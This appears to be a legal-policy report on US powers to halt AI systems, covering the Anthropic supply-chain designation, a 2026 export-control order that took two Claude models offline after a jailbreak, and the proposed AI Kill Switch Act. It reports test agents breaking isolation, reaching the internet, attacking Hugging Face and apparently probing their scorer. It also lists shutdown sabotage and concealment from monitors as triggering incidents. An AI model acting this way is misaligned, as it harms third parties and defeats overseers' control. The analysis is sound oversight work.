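If Hegseth had issued an order, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and sued immediately, as the steel companies did in 1952. The company was worth $380 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026), so a $10,000 fine would not have deterred it, though a prison sentence for an executive might have. The threat could also have worked without an order, since a company facing an uncertain lawsuit and the loss of a large customer may give in.

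### The supply-chain-risk designation

When the deadline arrived on 27 February, Trump instead told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also declared that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months while it changed suppliers.

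Two statutes allow such designations. One, in the defence procurement code, lets the Pentagon act alone and without notice, and limits court review. The other covers the whole government but normally gives the company 30 days to respond. In *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) found only one earlier public use of either statute, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. The defence statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and they argued that an open disagreement over contract terms was neither sabotage nor subversion.

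They accepted that the Pentagon had a real concern about reliability, because a supplier that can forbid certain uses may become a weak point during an operation. But the Pentagon could have let the contract end and bought from a competitor. Its explanation also fitted badly with its conduct. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's announcement. A day after the designation, OpenAI announced its own classified contract with the Pentagon, with what it said were similar limits, although critics doubted they were as strict.

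Anthropic challenged the government in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's ban and the designation under the defence procurement code. She found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under the other statute while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Anthropic could then sell to civilian agencies but was still shut out of Pentagon contracts. Endrias and Rozenshtein had predicted that the designation would fail quickly, but by April only one of the two designations had been blocked.

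The courts did not rule on the Defense Production Act in these early decisions because Hegseth had not issued an order under it. They also did not settle who would pay for Anthropic's lost business. In the usual lawsuit against an unlawful agency decision, a court can cancel the decision but cannot award damages.

For a government that wants to halt an AI system, the ban on contractors is the most relevant part of the dispute. Amazon and Google are large Pentagon contractors that also supply Anthropic with computing power. Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that if those companies had obeyed Hegseth's words literally, Anthropic would have lost the computing it needed to operate. Officials could thus have shut down most of Claude without seizing servers or ordering Anthropic to stop. But the statute only lets the Pentagon control its own purchases and some of its contractors' subcontracts.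 When the government wanted broad restrictions on contractors that used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, Congress passed a law.

### Taking the computing power away

The allocation power in the Defense Production Act might achieve something similar on a better legal basis. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, an allocation directive can make a firm stop producing an item, forbid it to use particular facilities, or divert them to another purpose. Officials could therefore direct a cloud company to remove a dangerous model from its machines and reserve them for defence work. The 1942 order that closed the gold mines is a precedent, because the War Production Board issued it under a wartime allocation law with very similar wording.

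But the gold mine order addressed a shortage. A government that emptied a data centre and left the machines idle would find it harder to explain what it was allocating and to whom. Courts can reject an official reason that is plainly a pretext, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 with the Commerce Department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census.

The argument would be strongest if the model were already attacking the electricity grid, because protecting critical infrastructure is part of national defence under the Act. It would be weak if officials only feared what the model might do next year.

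Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilians. AI chips might well qualify in 2026. H.R. 7688 would limit such control to one year, with a possible 180-day extension, according to the bill's text on BillSponsor. An order aimed at one data centre would probably not count as controlling general distribution, but it would leave the developer free to rent machines elsewhere.

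Officials could also use ordinary priority orders to buy up the computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model runs on 40,000 chips at one cloud company, which charges $3 per chip per hour. The government orders all of that capacity for 30 days:

40,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days × $3 = $86.4 million

The cloud company would be paid its normal price and would not have to compensate the developer for breaking their contract. The government would need real defence work for the machines to do, or the order would look like a pretext.

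Two First World War cases suggest that the developer might receive nothing unless it holds a right to the seized property itself. In the first, the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output for 1918, and a customer called Omnia lost a valuable contract for cheap steel. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had taken the steel and not the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. In the second, the government requisitioned the output of a power company at Niagara Falls, and the International Paper Company lost the water that drove its mill. The Court ruled for the paper company in 1931 because it owned a right to the water. A developer with a long lease on particular machines has a better claim than one that buys computing by the hour, which looks more like Omnia.

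None of these orders would take the weights from the developer, so a saved copy could run again on machines the government had missed.

The other titles could help officials prepare for a halt. Under Title VII, officials could require developers and cloud companies to report where they keep weights and which machines run them, which they would need to know before halting a system. A voluntary agreement could let competing developers stop a risky kind of training together with less fear of an antitrust suit, but no company has to join, and such agreements are slow to arrange. In 2020, during the pandemic, the government took about three months to set one up for medical supplies. Title III funds more production, so it could not easily fund a shutdown, but it might pay for replacement services for hospitals or power companies that depended on the model.

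### Laws that do allow takeover or closure

Other American statutes let officials take control of a facility or close it, a power the Defense Production Act no longer clearly gives them. Congress wrote those statutes for factories, telephone networks, nuclear plants and land.

| Law | What triggers it | What the owner receives | Could it reach a data centre? | Could it reach weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
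| Plant-seizure clause of the Selective Service law | A firm refuses or fails to fill a compulsory order for military or atomic energy supplies | A fair rental | Perhaps, to produce what the government ordered | Only indirectly, if they are on the seized machines |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act | For radio, a proclaimed national emergency; for wires and cables, a proclaimed war or threat of war | Just compensation for government use or control; no stated payment for closure | Its network connections, more clearly than its computers | No |
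| Declaration of Taking Act | A court filing and a deposit, when another law authorises the government to acquire the land | The deposit, then any further sum a court awards | Yes, the land and building | No |
| Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act | Congress declares war or a national emergency | Just compensation for damage from recapturing nuclear material or operating a plant; none stated for suspending a licence | Only a nuclear plant that supplies its power | No |

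The Selective Service clause is designed to get orders filled, so it fits the Pentagon's aim in February far better than it fits the aim of shutting a system down. Even for the Pentagon's aim it has a gap, because it covers "articles or materials", and access to an AI model over the internet is neither in any ordinary sense. The clause would apply much more easily to a maker of AI chips.

Section 706 is unusual because it expressly lets the president close facilities and remove equipment. The president can use this power over radio stations, and perhaps over a data centre's satellite link, after proclaiming any national emergency. Most data centres connect by fibre-optic cable, which falls under a stricter rule for wires, so the president would have to proclaim a war or a threat of war. Such a proclamation might be justified if a foreign state were using the model to attack the United States,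 but it is hard to see how an American company's model escaping its developers' control would justify one.

The government could argue that the servers are part of the communications network, because the Act's definition of wire communication includes services "incidental" to transmission. A court might accept this argument for the equipment that connects customers, but less readily for the chips that run a model. The government might only need to cut the connection, which would end the online service and stop the model from copying itself elsewhere. However, the model could keep running inside the building, and engineers who worked remotely would lose access. Since the Act promises payment only for use or control, a company that lost its connection would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment, and the gold mine ruling would be a serious obstacle.

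The Declaration of Taking Act of 1931 makes the government the owner of land as soon as it files a declaration and deposits the estimated compensation. A judge decides when the occupants must leave. Officials would still need another law authorising the purchase, and enough money for the deposit on the first day, which may be billions of dollars for a data centre. Taking the building would not necessarily include the computers in it, so the developer could ask for time to move them elsewhere.

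Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act is the best model for a law that would cover AI systems, though the section itself could affect one only by cutting the power from a nuclear plant. Private companies may run reactors only with a federal licence. If Congress declares war or a national emergency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend licences, enter a plant to recapture nuclear material, or order the plant to operate. Another section lets the commission recapture material or take over a plant without waiting for Congress or the usual hearings if it finds the case extremely important to national security or public safety.

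Congress could write similar rules for AI by licensing the most dangerous models and letting a regulator suspend a licence or take custody of the weights. If the costs were divided on the model of the nuclear rules, a company whose licence was suspended would bear its own losses, while the government would pay if it ran the company's facility for itself. Weights are much harder to recapture than nuclear material, however, because a company can copy them.

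## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline, and the AI Kill Switch Act

Congress has never passed a licensing law for AI models like the one for nuclear plants. When officials wanted to stop two models in June 2026, they used export controls, the rules on giving American technology to foreigners. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers within about five hours of receiving the order, and restored them by 1 July. Later that month two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the government explicit power to order an AI system shut down. As written, the bill would probably not have applied to the June case.

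### From a warning to a shutdown in about a day

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the company rated Mythos better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. A serious jailbreak, or way around these safeguards, could have given the public abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for Mythos's users.

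Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials on Thursday night that its researchers had found a jailbreak, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Reports disagree about what Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said and when. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites several reports that Jassy raised concerns about the model on Thursday. The Financial Times reported that he spoke to officials on Friday about advanced models in general.

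Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to Digital Today, Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took about 75 minutes to come to the phone and that three more calls followed. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. Anthropic let the deadline pass.

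The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Amodei and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke that evening, and Amodei said the order meant Anthropic could not make the model available. "That's the point," Lutnick replied, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *The Once And Future Fable #3*. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

### A ban on foreigners that reached everyone

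The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, but did not tell the company to switch anything off. It threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience without explaining why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

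Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The ban therefore covered foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that its other models would stay available.

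Lutnick's reply to Amodei suggests that officials expected and wanted this result. In practice they had issued a stop order in the form of a licence requirement, because that was the power they had.

### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, who had been the White House's adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable, and described the export controls as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

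Other officials complained about Anthropic's attitude, telling Axios that the company had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity (*They screwed us*, 2026). The complaint was legally weak, because the president had signed the order only ten days earlier, its testing process was voluntary and would not start until the end of July, and its text expressly declined to create a licensing requirement. A source close to Anthropic also said the company had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection.

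Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find too. The company had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours with the American and British governments and outside specialists, and nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release new models.

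The government's strongest point is that the danger did not depend on what the Amazon researchers had obtained. Fable and Mythos were the same model, which Anthropic itself thought too dangerous to release widely without safeguards. Once one way around those safeguards had been found, officials could not be sure on a Friday afternoon that there were no others.

But later evidence mostly favours Anthropic. In the company's own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws when given the same tasks. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including some much weaker ones. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. thezvi thought the finding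 trivial, but still thought Anthropic should have taken the model down when asked and argued about it afterwards. Doing so would probably have harmed the company less than the order did.

### Whether using a model is an export

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule usually requires. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

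Export controls fit some parts of an AI system better than others. Rozenshtein considers three things the government might have been trying to control:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on the servers when a customer uses a model online, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign staff and hardly any customers. It might even have kept out some of the researchers who could fix the problem.
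- **Dangerous answers.** Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. Some of a model's answers could fall under that definition, but most would not.
- **Any use of the model from abroad.** The June order needed this reading to justify cutting off ordinary customers, and it is the most doubtful of the three. Export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not go that far.

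Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The central question is whether a company has exported anything when a person abroad types a request and receives a reply, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats it as unsettled. thezvi doubted that the regulation could support a worldwide ban, because it concerns use in a short list of countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter applied to every country.

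Anthropic could have argued that it was exporting answers rather than the model, and kept serving customers from American machines. That would have been reckless, because criminal penalties were possible and the government was already hostile after the February dispute over military use of Claude. A lawsuit would have been safer but difficult. The 2018 Act exempts these decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies, so Anthropic would have had to argue that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. The Supreme Court's narrow reading of an emergency law in the tariff case would have helped with the latter argument.

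Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order either and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The lack of a required review helps explain how the department could act in an afternoon.

### What the order left alone, and who bore the cost

The order took nothing from Anthropic, which kept the weights, the computers and its ownership of both models. Its American employees could lawfully go on running and studying the models, and the company could keep training their successors. Rival models stayed online because, an official told Axios, none of them reached the level of Mythos.

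Officials were worried about what strangers might do with Fable, and the order probably dealt with that by removing the strangers' access. Like any stop order, it would have done nothing about stolen weights, and it would not have stopped a model acting on its own inside Anthropic's network. It also depended completely on Anthropic's cooperation, since no official went into a data centre.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let organisations on an approved list use Mythos again. The permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June Lutnick ended the controls after 18 days, writing that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. Fable returned worldwide the next day.

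Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, which mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases".

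In its account of the settlement, Anthropic mentions no payment from the government. The company probably had no right to one, because the 1958 gold mine ruling suggests that a short order to stop is not a taking. If anything, Anthropic gave value to the government by committing staff and computing power. If officials had demanded these as a condition of lifting the controls, Anthropic might have called the demand an illegal exaction, like the charge in the 1960 shipping case. But it described the commitments partly as work it was already doing and partly as its own proposals.

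The order also hurt customers. Organisations using Mythos to find flaws in their own software had to stop. British prime minister Keir Starmer reportedly asked for an exemption for British users and did not get one. Alex Stamos, a security specialist, told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States because they now saw political risk in relying on American models.

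*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) records that OpenAI delayed its next model in late June at the government's request, but under protest. No statute required the delay. One person familiar with the Anthropic order told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear and fair process set out in a statute. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which would provide part of such a process. It would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA.

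The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. It imposes duties on any company that operates such a system, offers it to others through an online service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year. Purely academic, personal and non-commercial operators are exempt.

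The revenue test would cover the largest developers but not a start-up whose first model was dangerous, at least until the year after that model earned $500 million. A company that only publishes its model weights for download might also fall outside the bill, depending on whether a download counts as a "similar mechanism" to an online service. A shutdown order would achieve little against such a company anyway, because the company could not recall the copies.

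Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider whether to require milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version, and whether any of these might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill does not mention stopping a training run.

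The power to give orders is narrower than the list of abilities. The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". There are four kinds:

1. Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
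3. The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. Control is lost, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. Without the exclusion, a developer could face a shutdown for discovering a problem during its own testing.

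The fourth kind is very broad. A shopping agent that bought unwanted items could count as pursuing an unintended goal. The main protection against overreaction is that the Secretary's order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

A company that receives an order must preserve the weights and the records of what the system did, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. Preserving the weights makes it possible to study the system later and restart it, but the company keeps the weights even if its own security was the problem.

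The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, within 60 days of receiving it. The department's answer could therefore take a week, and the court's perhaps much longer. The order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for restarting.

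Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, in each case after notice and a hearing. If a company had defied an order for as long as the June controls lasted, the maximum would have been:

18 days × $20 million = $360 million

That is a far more serious threat than the $10,000 fine in the Defense Production Act, though a very profitable model might earn more than $20 million a day. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

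The bill contains no provision on compensation. A company that lost months of revenue to a mistaken order could ask for the order to be lifted, but it would have to seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

### Would it have applied in June?

Anthropic would very probably have met the size tests through its earlier Claude models. But nothing reported in June looks like a covered incident. Nobody had died, nobody reported damage approaching $100 million, and Fable had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from its developer. Its safeguards had failed to stop some users from getting what they asked for. Officials might have argued that this let the model pursue a goal its developer did not intend, but that would stretch the definition. Even then, the exclusion for structured testing might have applied, because the Amazon researchers were testing the model.

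The government's real worry was what might happen next, but the bill does not let the Secretary act on a risk alone. It mentions a "credible risk" of an incident only in describing the measures that companies might have to be ready to take. This makes the bill a poor tool for prevention, but it also protects companies from orders based on speculation, such as the one Anthropic thought it had received.

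| | The June order | An order under the AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A national security concern that the letter did not explain | An incident that has occurred outside testing |
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary, with no formal review by other agencies | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| What the company must do | Get a licence before any foreigner can use the model | Take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown |
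| Weights | Stayed with the company | The company must preserve them |
| Challenge | Very limited review in court | A petition within 48 hours and review by an appeals court |
| End | When the department withdrew it, after 18 days | No date or conditions |
| Compensation | None announced | No provision |

The bill would leave the export rules in place, so a future Commerce Secretary who could not show that an incident had occurred could still send a letter like the one in June. That would avoid both the petition and the report to Congress that the bill requires.

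### Would it have applied to the Hugging Face break-in?

The bill's supporters relied mostly on a different event. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, set up a message board and got onto the internet. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Independent investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

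This episode looks much more like loss of control than the June case does. The agents pursued something OpenAI had not intended and left the place where OpenAI had meant to keep them. But the episode began in a test, and the bill excludes testing. *Broadband Breakfast*'s "Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill" (2026) points out this difficulty and adds that one of the models was unreleased, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

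A court could rule either way on each of these obstacles. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents attacking another company over the internet are plainly outside one. OpenAI could answer that the break-in was still part of "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The requirement to offer a system to others appears in the definition of a covered company, not in the definition of a covered system, so a company that qualifies through its public models might also have duties over its unreleased ones.

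The exclusion may be an accident of timing. The text on Lieu's website has a printing date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. Congress could fix this by specifying that the exclusion ends when a system leaves its test environment.

Even a corrected bill would not have stopped the attack. The Secretary can give orders only to the company responsible, and for four days nobody outside OpenAI knew which company that was, and apparently nobody inside it did either. The bill also gives companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. An order might have helped afterwards by keeping the agents off until OpenAI had repaired its test environment. Hugging Face could act sooner because it controlled the machines under attack.

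### What other laws provide, and what usually stops a harmful system

Few countries have a clearer law. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. Only three of those reach a system that is already running:

- **The European Union's AI Act** requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but no public authority may press it. The European Commission can separately order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market.
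- **South Korea's** law on digital services lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Unlike the American bill, it allows officials to act before the harm. But Perez doubts that it would work in a real emergency, because so many agencies share the power and none has the job of preparing to use it.
- **Vietnam's** AI law, in force since March 2026, lets authorities suspend or recall a system after a serious incident.

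None of the 40 fully explains how to coordinate a shutdown, what to preserve or when the system may restart. The American bill handles preservation better but also doesn't fully explain when a system may restart. The June controls at least ended in stages, with approved users regaining access before everyone else.

Perez also studied whether anything stops AI systems that cause harm. Two AI models from rival companies independently classified 1,400 incidents from a public database, and Perez settled their disagreements by rules fixed in advance. After screening, 1,213 incidents remained, and in 972 of them (about 80 per cent) nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, the company itself withdrew the system in 76 cases, a government agency stopped it in 58, a court in 41, a platform or cloud provider in 34, and a technical cut-off built into the system in only 32.

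Perez judged that a stop had been possible in 632 of the incidents where nothing stopped the system, but that legal authority was missing in 506 of them and the technology in 126. Most of the incidents involved things like deepfakes, fraud and biased decisions, and Perez counted fake content spread through online platforms as a legal gap by convention, so these totals seem to be only limited evidence for giving officials more power. Among systems that act with little human supervision, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Most of the 35 were vehicles and robots, so they are only a rough guide to AI models in data centres.

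For the kind of system the Kill Switch Act addresses, then, the duty to build and maintain a working shutdown may matter more than the power to order one. Perez would go further than the bill, with a duty to maintain a means of stopping an autonomous system at every point where someone could halt it, and emergency powers over the infrastructure such systems run on. In the Hugging Face case, an official who could give orders to cloud companies might have been more useful than one who could give orders only to a developer nobody had identified.

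### Objections, replies and the bill's prospects

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would turn off and what would justify it. The bill names the Secretary of Homeland Security as the official who would use them. It is less complete on what would be turned off, because it lists four actions but does not explain what "shut down" means for a model that runs on several cloud companies' machines, or for copies that other businesses have built into their products. The bill is weakest on what would justify a shutdown. Its definition of lost control could cover a trivial mistake, and it would exclude an obvious danger if no incident had occurred yet.

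An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that a compulsory switch could become a security weakness. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device promoted by the US government in the 1990s that gave officials a way to read protected messages. The article calls instead for compulsory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear rules on liability.

The comparison is only partly fair, because the Clipper Chip gave the government a way to decrypt communications, whereas the bill leaves the switch with the company and lets officials order its use. Large developers can already cut off their customers, as Anthropic did in an evening. But a single control that could disable a service used by hospitals and power companies would be a valuable target for attackers, and the bill does not set security standards for it.

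The sponsors mainly answer critics by arguing that doing nothing is more dangerous. Lieu argues that powerful systems can already behave dangerously and resist human intervention, and that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut them down. Moran, whose party has been warier of regulation, says that AI should keep advancing and that the bill only preserves people's ability to control it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call (*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026) that no existing law guarantees that developers can switch off their most powerful models.

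Lieu said on 1 December that Congress should set broad standards and let agencies fill in the details, because specific requirements could soon need revision (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). This approach is reasonable for the technical rules but harder to defend for the definition of an incident, which determines when the government may close a business.

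At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, and told Bloomberg Government that "it can be done in a lame duck session". If it does not pass, it will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and Lieu will have to reintroduce it. He will be in a stronger position then, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there. He also plans a wider bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure that would set federal standards and let states strengthen them.

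## Requisition, stop order or buyout: which halts a dangerous AI system soonest and at what cost

The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials order a shutdown, but the company would keep the weights and have no guarantee of compensation. Under a requisition or a buyout, the government would take the weights and pay the company. The earlier cases give some idea of how long each route takes.

### Ten cases side by side

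| Case | From decision to control | Legal basis | Who set the price | Payment | Staff | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1917 | Two days | Army funding act of 1916 | Congress, by formula | Yearly, under an Act passed almost three months later | Cooperated | Heavy losses for taxpayers |
| Omaha laundry, 1942 | One day after the court filing | Second War Powers Act | A jury, then higher courts | Still in dispute in 1949 | Most stayed | Regular customers left |
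| Gold mines, 1942 | Seven days until miners could break no new ore | Wartime allocation law | Supreme Court, at zero | None | Few miners moved to copper | Almost 33 months of closure for little gain |
| Montgomery Ward, April 1944 | Two days | War Labor Disputes Act, disputed | Nobody | None settled | Chairman refused and soldiers removed him | He kept managing by telephone |
| Steel mills, 1952 | Hours | None | Nobody | None settled | Managers stayed, under protest | Court ended the seizure after 55 days |
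| AIG, 2008 | Hours | Federal Reserve Act, disputed | The government; AIG's board accepted | Loan at once | Stayed, some for retention bonuses | More than six years in court |
| Uniper, 2022 | Three months, after 75 days of talks | Energy security law | Negotiation | When the sale closed | Company agreed to the deal | Losses outgrew the first agreement |
| British Steel, 2025 | Hours after Parliament acted | One-day Act | Left to an independent valuer | Unsettled | Cooperated | £1.3 million a day and no exit plan |
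| Nexperia, 2025 | Same day | Dutch supply law of 1952 | Nobody | None | European executives helped, Chinese unit resisted | Export ban and chip shortage |
| Two Claude models, 2026 | About five hours | Export controls, disputed | Nobody | None announced | Company complied | Later tests undercut the reason for the order |

Nine of the ten took effect within about a week. The exception is Uniper, the only case in which the state and the owner agreed on a value before control changed hands. So most of the delay in a buyout seems to come from settling the price. Orders and requisitions are about equally quick because both postpone that step.

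These times start at the decision and leave out what came before it. British officials had talked to Jingye for two years before they took over the steelworks, and the 1952 steel dispute had run for months. In an AI emergency, officials might have only a weekend before they had to decide.

Legal authority made little difference to speed. Truman seized the steel mills within hours without a statute, and Wilson, who had one, took two days to take over the railways. But because Truman had no statute, he lost in court and had to give the mills back. A developer that won a similar case could restart its model that afternoon.

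None of these governments faced a company that could have switched off a dangerous product but flatly refused, so the evidence about such refusals is thin. Anthropic let an informal deadline pass in June 2026 but obeyed the written order the same evening.

### A price set by a court, or by the owner

The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described the underlying choice in a 1972 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. Under a *property rule*, others can get the property only at a price the owner accepts, as when a homeowner sells to a neighbour. Under a *liability rule*, someone else may take or damage the property without the owner's consent but must pay a value that a court or another outside body sets, as when a government takes a home to build a road.

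Their example of why consent can fail was a piece of land called Guidacre. A thousand people own equal plots there, and each values their plot at $8,000. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million in total, to turn the land into a park. The land is worth $8 million to its owners, so everyone could gain from a sale. But the town needs every plot. If 999 owners sell for $8,000, the last one can demand up to $2,008,000. Each owner therefore has a reason to wait and be last, and the sale may never happen because of this holdout problem.

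Holdouts can be a worse problem when a government buys out a dangerous AI model than when a town buys land. A town that buys 999 of the thousand plots it wants for a park still has most of a park, but a government that buys every copy of a model except one may not have halted anything. If a developer, a cloud company and several customers hold working copies, each could ask for nearly as much as the whole halt is worth.

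Under a liability rule, an owner can't block a seizure by holding out for a higher price, but the court may set compensation too low. The Omaha laundry ruling excluded any value that only the owner placed on the property. A government that pays less than the owner's real loss may also seize property it should have left alone.

Calabresi and Melamed applied the same idea to a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. There are four possible rules, and three of them correspond to a way of halting an AI system:

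- **The neighbours can stop the factory without paying.** An unpaid stop order works this way.
- **The factory may carry on but must pay for the damage.** This is ordinary liability, and it halts nothing by itself.
- **The factory may carry on unless the neighbours buy its agreement to stop.** This is a buyout.
- **The neighbours can stop the factory but must pay for its loss.** This is a requisition, or a stop order with compensation.

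The Arizona Supreme Court used the last rule in the same year. The developer Del Webb had built a retirement town close to an existing cattle feedlot, whose flies and smell were bothering the residents. The court ordered the feedlot to move or close and made Del Webb pay the reasonable cost.

### What each day of delay costs

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much speed is worth. Suppose a dangerous AI system does $1 million of harm on its first day, $2 million on its second and so on, because it reaches more people and machines. If it runs for n days before anyone halts it:

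harm before the halt = $1 million × (1 + 2 + … + n) = $1 million × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

A one-day order allows $1 million of harm. If the owner goes to court and keeps officials out for 30 days, the harm is $465 million. A 180-day buyout takes six times as long as the contested seizure and allows 35 times as much harm, or $16,290 million.

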